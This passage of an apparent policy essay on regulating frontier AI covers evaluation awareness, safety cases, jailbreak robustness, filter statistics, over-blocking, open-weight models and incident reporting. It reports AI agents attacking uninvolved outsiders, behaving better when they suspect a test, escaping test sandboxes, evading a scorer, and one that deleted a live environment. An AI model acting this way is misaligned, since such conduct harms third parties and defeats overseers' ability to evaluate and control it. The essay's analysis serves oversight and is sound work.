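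These changes make tests less realistic. An agent without internet access lacks tools that a real attacker would have, so the test may understate what it can do. Tight restrictions also make the environment look more like a laboratory. A regulator should accept this for the most capable models, and probably ought to approve the test environment before anyone runs a dangerous test, much as governments license laboratories that handle pathogens. OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the problem isn't limited to one company's models or one institute's mistakes.

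### When a model recognises the test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a named permitted target, to measure how often they targeted an uninvolved outsider instead. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

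The large drop in attack rates may partly reflect a real improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. Models generally don't attack when their reasoning raises the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they respect their limits. Mythos 5's reasoning raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, and the later models' reasoning did so far more often.

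Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, this rules out a rate above 1%. But they consisted of 100 scenarios repeated three times, and if repetitions always gave the same result, the evidence would rule out only a rate above 3%. Test recognition weakens the evidence further. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no upper bound.

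An evaluator can't easily find out which case applies. Mythos 5 mentioned the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the answer. But the Network also warns that a model may notice a test without saying so, and calls measuring unspoken awareness an open research problem. Hiding the clues is also hard. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment with some countermeasures, and the agent still worked out AISI's name.

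A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning stated that its tools' results were fabricated. Perhaps it would have been more careful with real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Models also say this when the situation is real. Mythos 5 said it about a real person, and OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. A bad test result therefore deserves more weight than a good one.

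A model may also score low for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. GPT-5.5 attempted no attacks in 500 runs, but its reasoning shows that it mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. An inspector who saw only that both models scored zero would have treated them as equally trustworthy, though GPT-5.5 might well behave worse where an attack is easier.

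Regulators need to observe how a model behaves, because asking it what it would do can miss behavior that contradicts its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the original incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 generally said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

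### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Since no single test settles the matter, developers and evaluators increasingly combine their evidence in a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs have written safety cases for decades. A typical one has a main claim, smaller claims that together imply it, evidence for each, and the assumptions on which the whole thing rests. For the refund agent, a very short version might read:

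> Wrongful refunds by this version of the agent will cost the retailer no more than $2,000 a month on average. The agent handles 20,000 requests a month and breaches its limits in fewer than 1 in 1,000, so we expect at most 20 breaches. The payment system rejects anything above $100 per order, so each breach costs at most $100. The evidence is 3,000 trials without a breach, a review of the payment system's code, and 500 failed attempts to exceed the cap. We assume that the trials resemble real requests, that the agent and its tools don't change, and that the number of requests stays about the same.

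The arithmetic is right, and the cap does much of the work. Even a poor agent can't lose $10,000 on a kettle.

A reviewer attacks the case by looking for a way the main claim could be false even if every supporting statement is true. For example, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 applies to ordinary customers, but a fraudster who finds one email that works will send it again. Using it on 2,000 orders at $100 each would cost the retailer $200,000. The reviewer would ask for a daily limit on total refunds, or for evidence that somebody would notice the pattern within hours. They would also object that the case counts only the retailer's losses and ignores customers whose valid requests the agent refuses.

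The reviewer can also challenge the evidence by asking whether the trials used the current version, how many scripts they came from, whether the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and whether the company left out other tests it ran. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation needs evaluators to state such assumptions explicitly and defend them. Otherwise, an assumption that seems harmless, such as "the trials resemble real requests", goes unchecked.

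So far, the main argument that a model is safe has often been that it lacks dangerous abilities. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Once a model has such an ability, the developer has to argue that the model won't use it or that something would stop the model from using it, and both are harder to show by testing.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Since the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, a regulator should assign someone to try to disprove it and give them enough time to do so.

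### Who decides that the evidence is enough

The Network's guidance doesn't cover this decision, and no standard threshold exists elsewhere. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what testing standards CAISI, the US body, would use in its new voluntary tests. A regulator must still allow or refuse a release, even when the evidence is inconclusive. Delaying a safe system mostly harms the developer and its customers, while much of the harm from releasing a dangerous one falls on the public. The developer therefore shouldn't be the one to choose the confidence level, although it knows the most about the system.

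The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. Torchbearer Community, a newsletter, complains that outside testing can leave outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas makers of drugs and aircraft must prove that their products are safe. The difference is large when failures are rare. Suppose that an agent passes 100 trials. If the regulator must prove that the agent fails more than once in 1,000 cases, the regulator has no evidence and the agent goes on sale. If the developer must prove that the agent fails less often than that, the developer needs another 2,900 trials. Placing the burden on the developer seems right for uses that could kill people, but would be excessive for a system that suggests film titles.

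Testing also needs an agreed stopping point. A developer whose agent fails can keep making small changes and retesting until it passes by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-trial test. If the developer tries ten times with changes that make no difference, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To deal with this, the regulator can require developers to register each test before running it and to report every result. The Network regards preregistration as best practice. An evaluator can still stop early for a good reason. For example, an AISI tool ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, regardless of whether the result is favourable.

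In practice, commercial schedules often determine how long a system is tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before it let agents based on Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, and Anthropic acknowledged that a short review could hardly reproduce long tasks on a real network. The Institute concludes that testing before release remains necessary but can't be the main means of control. A day is too short to test tasks that last 34 hours, and even a year would be no guarantee. It therefore makes more sense to grant permission in stages, with a small number of users and limited tools at first.

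Whoever decides should publish enough detail for others to disagree, because a hospital or a rival evaluator can learn almost nothing from the word "passed" alone. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reports that let readers understand, trust and responsibly use the results. For the refund agent, that would mean reporting at least the number of distinct scripts, the number of breaches, the computing budget and any signs that the model recognised the test.

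### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification aims to prove that a system meets its specification, rather than estimate this from repeated trials. For the refund agent's payment system, the mathematical specification might be that for every order and every sequence of requests, the total refunded never exceeds $100. A proof of this would cover every request, including those no one has tested.

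Researchers can prove that conventional software does what its specification requires. In 2009 a team in Australia did this for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which is why few companies have done the same. Researchers have also proved properties of small neural networks. In 2017 one group did so for experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units in its hidden layers. The inputs were distances, speeds and angles, so the researchers could write the desired behaviour as inequalities.

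A general-purpose model has many billions of weights, and its inputs are mostly language. Scale may be a smaller problem than specification, because nobody can completely specify the world in which the system acts. For example, a fraudster's letter can be identical to one sent by a bank, so no formula applied to the text can tell them apart. A proof that the model never produces "harmful" text would be only as useful as its definition of harm.

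Supporters of verification reply that the proof can use a simplified model of the world with cautious assumptions, as bridge engineers do when they plan for heavier lorries than they expect. This is convincing where the relevant facts are physical and well understood, such as the pressure in a boiler. It's much less convincing where they depend on how people behave, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of an employee whom an agent might persuade to raise its limit.

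Proofs have become easier to produce since 2025, as AI models have gone from solving competition problems to writing long, computer-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so a regulator doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. Proofs that once took a specialist team years may now take little enough work for regulators to require them for the software around an AI system, including payment limits, access permissions and the barriers that separate a test from the internet.

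When AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hard part becomes writing the right specification. Suppose a model proves that no single refund exceeds $100. The checker accepts the proof, and the agent pays two refunds of $70 on the same order. The theorem is true, but it doesn't match the retailer's rule, and only someone who reads the statement closely will notice. AI can help draft specifications too, but a person with authority still has to decide what the system ought to do. No one has used AI to prove that a large general-purpose model behaves as intended, so regulators still depend on testing for the model itself.

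Even a correct proof about the right rule applies only to the system it describes. Anthropic's partner had intended to cut its exercises off from the internet, but the machines that ran the tests were set up differently, so the models reached real companies. A valid proof that the planned configuration had no internet access would not have prevented this.

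## Judging whether safeguards prevent misuse

Tests of whether a system works as intended mostly count accidental failures. A safeguard against misuse has to hold against people who look for its weaknesses, try again after each refusal, and tell others what worked. A filter could stop 99% of the harmful requests in a test and still fail every time against someone who has found its weak point. Before testing a safeguard, a regulator therefore has to decide who the safeguard should stop.

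### Who might misuse a system, and for what

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what they want, how much skill and money they have, and how much the system adds to what they could do without it. A fraudster could write a convincing fake bank letter in an hour without AI, so a model mostly saves time, though enough to send thousands of different letters. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may have years to work on it but lack the training. A government's hacking team is already skilled and wants to attack more targets at once. A safeguard that takes a day to defeat would put off most fraudsters but barely delay the hacking team.

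Researchers call the system's contribution "uplift". Anthropic uses the word for information or advice that helps malicious actors cause serious harm and that they couldn't have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons, the level at which it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, at which it would replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

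Uplift is difficult to measure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a trial in which Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on demanding scenarios with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario, which involved viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model seems to have saved people a lot of time on plans that probably wouldn't have worked. The trial also relied on estimates by graders and participants, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but doubts that trials like this would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

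How broad safeguards have to be depends on which attackers they are meant to stop. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026 it was also worried about well-resourced groups, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help them. Much of what such a group would ask looks like ordinary research, so when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

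### The layers and their weaknesses

A trained refusal adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model and comes with every copy of it. But the model can't check who is asking, because it has only the conversation as evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and that it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A new version can therefore be more capable but have weaker refusals. The safety instructions in Anthropic's chat application improved the results, but a business that builds a product on the model may write different instructions.

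Filters, which developers usually call classifiers, are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. They can do more than allow or block a request. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. The usual weakness of filters is that they lack context. A security tester and a criminal may ask the same question, and some harm becomes visible only across many requests that each look innocent.

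Account monitoring partly addresses that problem by looking for patterns across a user's requests. The developer has to keep records to do this, and Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for Fable and Mythos. That is awkward for hospitals and banks that don't let suppliers store their data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on records kept in the customer's systems. Monitoring often catches misuse only after the model has answered, and a suspended user may come back with a new account.

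Identity checks make it harder for banned users to come back, because they connect an account to a real person or organisation. That connection also deters people who fear prosecution. But a passport doesn't show what its holder intends, and a criminal may be using somebody else's account. Strict checks also exclude honest users who lack the right documents.

Tiered access relies on these checks to give trusted users fewer restrictions. The developer can then keep the public version strict while still giving some professionals the model's full ability. The typical weakness is that each trusted account becomes more valuable to a thief or a disgruntled employee.

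### One filter and 100 million requests

Serious misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so most of the requests that even a very accurate filter flags are harmless. Suppose a system receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter would flag 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

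| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | about 100,000 |
| Let through | 10 | about 99.9 million |

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add 10 true alarms but remove no false ones. Even a filter that wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless requests would raise 10,000 false alarms, about ten for each true one.

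The developer therefore has to be careful about what an alarm triggers, because banning every flagged user would punish many honest people. Employees who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 3,400 hours to review them all. A slower and more accurate second filter could help. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones, about 940 true alarms and 2,000 false ones would remain, few enough for a person to reasonably review. However, the two filters together would miss about 60 harmful requests instead of 10.

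A safeguard that misses only ten requests in 100 million may still not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the developer suspends accounts at the third alarm, the chance falls to about 3% per account. But an honest user would trigger a third false alarm after about 3,000 requests on average, and a busy coding agent might send that many in a week. The developer would have to let old alarms expire or have someone review the account before suspending it.

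### When several layers fail together

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, together they miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If each of three safeguard layers misses 10% of harmful requests, and the layers fail independently, one harmful request in 1,000 gets through. If all three miss the same requests, 100 in 1,000 get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Real systems are usually somewhere in between. If half of each layer's failures are on requests that defeat all three, about 50 in 1,000 get through, which is 50 times as many as with independent layers.

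Safeguard layers in an AI system can fail together for several reasons. A developer may train the filter on the same examples as the model's refusals, so that both have the same gaps. If one language model misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, another often will too. One configuration error can switch off several layers at once. Identity checks are more likely to fail independently, because whether a forged document passes doesn't depend on how a request is worded.

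A regulator can measure how well two layers of safeguards work together by testing the second layer on the attacks that got past the first. If a model fails to refuse 10% of attacks, and a filter misses 10% of all attacks but 60% of those the model failed to refuse, the two layers together let through 6% of attacks. They would let through only 1% if their failures were independent. If a developer reports only a separate miss rate for each layer, the regulator can't tell how many attacks get past both.

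When Fable's filter flags a request, a weaker fallback model normally answers it, and that model's own safeguards also need testing. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) observes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 came from the fallback model. These breaks are less serious than a break of Fable itself because the attacker gets help from a weaker model, but an inspector who tested only Fable would have missed all of them.

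### One model in two versions

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products at the same price. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it through one of two verification programmes.

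In most Claude applications, Fable requests flagged for cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5. Businesses that connect their own software to the model have to set up this fallback themselves, so their products may behave differently from Anthropic's applications even with the same model and filter.

The published test scores don't show how well the separation works. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that differences between the two versions' results come from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards barely lowered the score there. But for hacking, the table gives only Mythos's scores, such as 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, so readers can't tell how much of that ability remains available to the public. Anthropic did publish a hacking comparison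 for the original Fable 5. The filters prevented any progress on those tests, but nobody in the tests was trying to evade them.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on the safeguards for each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different protection on different platforms and access tiers. It also recommends that developers add oversight when they relax restrictions for vetted researchers. That seems right, because vetting happens mostly before access begins, and someone may steal a laboratory's password months after the laboratory passes the check.

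### What over-blocking costs

The strongest case for tiered access comes from research in which the same ability is both useful and dangerous. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Its models outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. This ability could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. No filter can reliably distinguish the two uses based on the question alone, so the developer needs to know something about the person asking.

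Blocking such questions for everyone would hinder legitimate work. Anthropic reports that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and people who defend computer networks need to ask how attacks work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards overly broad.

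Anthropic's figure at launch, that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, is an average over all users. If biologists made up 2% of sessions and the filter interrupted every one of them, the average could still be below 5%, while the model would be almost useless for biology. Safeguards also interrupt some work unrelated to the dangerous subject. According to paddo, cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on a general test of computer tasks that had no cybersecurity content.

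Anthropic has since narrowed some of the restrictions. It updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, and Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1's cyber filters also produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

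A wide margin is easy to defend in a model's first weeks, when nobody knows how well the filter works in real use, but harder to defend if it still keeps honest researchers from working six months later. A regulator could require developers to publish false-alarm rates for particular groups, such as biologists and security professionals, and to decide on applications for trusted access within a fixed time. Otherwise the programmes will favour large companies that can spare staff to handle applications, and researchers who get no answer may turn to an open-weight model with no safeguards.

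The GovAI report also recommends that developers publish false-alarm rates on harmless requests alongside the performance of their safeguards. Both figures need to come from the same version of the filter at the same setting. Otherwise a company could quote the catch rate of a strict filter and the false-alarm rate of a lenient one.

### How much work does it take to get through?

People who evaluate safeguards look at coverage, robustness and speed of repair. Safeguards have good coverage if they respond to every kind of harm in the threat model, including when nobody tries to disguise a request. A filter that recognises only English may have poor coverage even if it catches every harmful request in English.

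Robustness is how well safeguards hold under attack, and testers usually measure it by the effort a red team needs to get past them. Testers pay particular attention to universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In a separate test, an outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

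Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing is limited evidence that the safeguards will hold after release. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three per 1,000 hours. After release, 10,000 people could each spend an hour on the model in a single day, and at that rate they could find about 30. Testers' skill also matters more than the time they spend. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief initial test, while the paid testers found none. A regulator should therefore ask who did the testing, what access they had, what they already knew about the safeguards and how long they spent.

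Jailbreaks that aren't universal can also cause trouble. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 was much narrower, but it still led the US government to restrict the model. There was no agreed way to describe how serious it was. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to help developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. Quartz (2026) lists its four factors: how much ability the attacker gains, over how broad a range of tasks, how easily they can turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the method. The scale would be useful to a regulator, but companies shouldn't be the only ones to score their own failures, since a low score may keep a product on sale.

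A scale for rating safeguards would also be more informative than praise. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", although Amazon had just bypassed the old ones. The old safeguards could still have been strong if the bypass was narrow, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model would learn more from how many hours the bypass took and what an attacker gained.

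Speed of repair should be measured from the first misuse until the repair works for every user. A developer that fixes weaknesses within a day of hearing about them may still have left one open for months. Anthropic released its filter for the Amazon technique nearly three weeks after the government's order, and Amazon had reported the technique before the order. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also describes a programme through which security researchers can report other possible bypasses, which can shorten the time before the developer learns of them. After a repair, the inspector should test variations of the reported technique, because a filter can block 99% of attempts using one technique and still miss a similar one.

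### AISI's method and results

AISI has published a way to turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises an example safety case that it wrote with Redwood Research and others, for an imaginary developer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Red teams attack the safeguards and record how much effort it takes to get harmful help. Because testing everything at once is often impractical, they test the layers separately and combine the results.
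2. The developer puts the results into an "uplift model", together with estimates of how many people might attempt misuse and how much the AI would help them. The model estimates how many would give up or lose time because of the safeguards.
3. The developer compares the resulting risk with a limit that it set beforehand.
4. After release, it keeps measuring the risk, for instance by continuing the tests or paying for reports of new jailbreaks. If the risk rises above the limit, it improves the safeguards or changes who can use the system.

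Here is an example of the second step, using invented numbers. Suppose 200 people a year attempt a particular crime, and 1% succeed without AI, resulting in 2 crimes. With unrestricted help from a model, 5% would succeed, resulting in 10 crimes, so the uplift is 8. Now suppose the safeguards take weeks to defeat, and three quarters of these people give up on the model. The 50 who persist commit 2.5 crimes on average and the other 150 commit 1.5, for a total of 4. The safeguards have cut the uplift from 8 crimes to 2. The fourth step is necessary because if somebody then publishes an easy jailbreak, all 200 can use the model and the uplift returns to 8, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

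This method is better than a list of blocked attacks because it connects the test to the harm. Its weakest input is the number of people who give up, because criminals are hard to survey and a developer can lower the estimated harm by assuming that they give up easily. The combined result in the first step also depends on whether the layers fail together. A regulator should ask to see how the answer changes under less favourable assumptions. For example, if only half of the 200 gave up, the uplift would be 4 crimes instead of 2.

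AISI's tests show clear progress. Computer Weekly reported in December 2025 that the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. UKTN (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, which would turn a ten-minute attack into one that takes almost seven hours. That will discourage someone who is just curious, but a criminal group can spend a working day on an attack. AISI also found some way to bypass the safeguards in every system it tested.

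In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that more capable models tend to be only slightly harder to jailbreak, and that the large gains came from companies that deliberately invested in filters and additional training. Protection varies by developer, type of access and subject. For one model, a jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse took about five hours, but that figure doesn't apply to other kinds of harm. So a regulator can't assume that next year's model will be safer because it is more capable, or that a developer that protects well against biological weapons also protects well against fraud.

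Such testing also improves the safeguards. Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several early versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the government testers found weaknesses before and after release. AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

Most of this evidence concerns refusals and filters. The GovAI report points out that today's evaluations largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. An inspector could test these too, by applying for trusted access with invented credentials, or by having authorised testers behave like suspicious customers and measuring how long the developer takes to notice. Banks and airports already face similar tests. Until AI developers do too, the claim that identity checks and monitoring will catch what filters miss is mostly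 an assumption.

### Models that anyone can download

Filters, account monitoring, identity checks and tiered access work only when users reach the model through its developer, so they don't prevent misuse of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The only safeguard left is the model's trained refusals, which users can often remove. The developer can't repair or recall the downloaded copies.

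Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit.

How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the leading open models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

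The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used simulated company networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The one it describes has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests, and the networks lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

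Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put it at about 5.7 months for hacking, and UK AISI cites outside data that suggest four to eight months for general ability. Even so, open models may not catch up with the next jump. AISI warns that its own result doesn't predict whether they will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest advances it has measured. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, though, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

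Open models are also cheap to run. One attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

For a criminal, the practical gap between open and closed models may be smaller than 4 to 7 months. Researchers who compare the two usually want to know the most each can do, so NIST, the US standards agency, switched off the safeguards of American closed models when it compared them with the Chinese model Kimi K3. But the public gets those American models with their safeguards on, and a criminal who can't get past them may find an unrestricted model that is half a year behind more useful than the best model on the market.

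Safeguards on a closed model therefore mostly delay misuse. If the gap stays the same, an ability that first appears in a closed model will be available without safeguards 4 to 7 months later. AISI regards this delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses.

There is still a good case for openness. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Users can adapt the model to their work and pay only for computing, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. AISI points out that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. An inspector can examine an open model without the developer's permission, which helps a regulator with weak powers considerably. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also mentions easier collaboration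 as a benefit.

For most models these benefits easily outweigh the risk, because the model can't do anything very dangerous. The difficult cases are models with a dangerous ability that no earlier open model had. Before such a release, a regulator should want tests of a copy with the refusals already removed, since criminals will use that version. The developer can also leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, or stage the release by offering the model through its own service for a few months first, since it can't change course once the weights are out.

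Developers will often argue that a release adds little because a similar model is already available. This argument fits the definition of uplift, and it is sometimes correct. But if regulators compare each new model only with those already available, a series of small increases in danger can lead to an ability that no regulator would have approved all at once. A regulator could guard against this by comparing each model both with what people can already download and with a limit that doesn't change when a competitor releases something new. However, this limit would sometimes stop a careful developer from releasing a model that is barely better than one already on thousands of computers.

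## Watching systems in use and stopping them

Even a well-tested AI system meets situations in use that its tests did not cover. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI security, intelligence and digital investigation for *Signals in the Noise* (2026). They concluded that the central gap lies between the laboratory and the institution where a system runs, alongside old software and operators who only partly understand it. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed a user's misconfigured permissions. The agent and the permissions may both have been at fault, but no test of the model alone would have revealed the permissions problem.

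Bollinger and colleagues warn that as agents prove useful, people review the agents' work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. A regulator therefore has to watch how people supervise a system as well as what the system does.

### Control before release

Waiting for release is also too late, because developers first use their strongest models internally, where outsiders see very little of them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that these internal models include some without safeguards, some that developers have tuned to be dangerous for research purposes, and some with access to the company's own training infrastructure.

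AISI's October paper on best practice followed a commitment by the UK Prime Minister to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The paper treats controls during development as urgent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes a similar position and argues that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would require a check during training, months before there is a product. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

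US agencies published a more concrete list in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) Much of it is ordinary computer security, applied to an agent that may behave like an intruder:

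- Give each agent only the access that its task needs, and let it reach only listed network addresses.
- Run it on machines that staff discard afterwards, so that it can't leave anything behind for later agents.
- Limit messages between agents to intended channels.
- Restrict any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.
- Build the means to block or terminate agents quickly, and rehearse using them.

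The guidance tells companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. That is a sensible assumption after a summer in which agents from two developers escaped from tests. But a company can formally comply with every item and still have a monitor that misses the behaviour it is meant to detect. UK AISI has begun attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to test how well they work, and a regulator should want the results.

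GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators continuously assess at least three things inside a developer: how it monitors its own agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate a serious finding. Escalation matters most, because an evaluator who sees an agent copying model weights can't wait for the next report.

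California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the summaries are due every three months by default, though a developer may specify another reasonable schedule. They can help officials spot a trend, but they're of little use for stopping a system.

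### What counts as an incident

A company will usually learn that something has gone wrong before its regulator does, so the regulator depends on the company having a duty to report. The law's definition of an incident determines what the company has to report.

The US guidance defines a "control incident" broadly, as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident can happen in development, testing or use, even if no outsider is affected. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. It excludes cases in which an attacker's hidden instructions directed the agent, because somebody did instruct the action.

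SB 53 is much narrower. It defines "critical safety incidents" as harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026 without injuring anyone. The deception clause might cover their attempts to evade the scorer, but this is open to dispute, so it is unclear whether the law requires a developer to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

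The deadlines differ just as much.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, California | Such an incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
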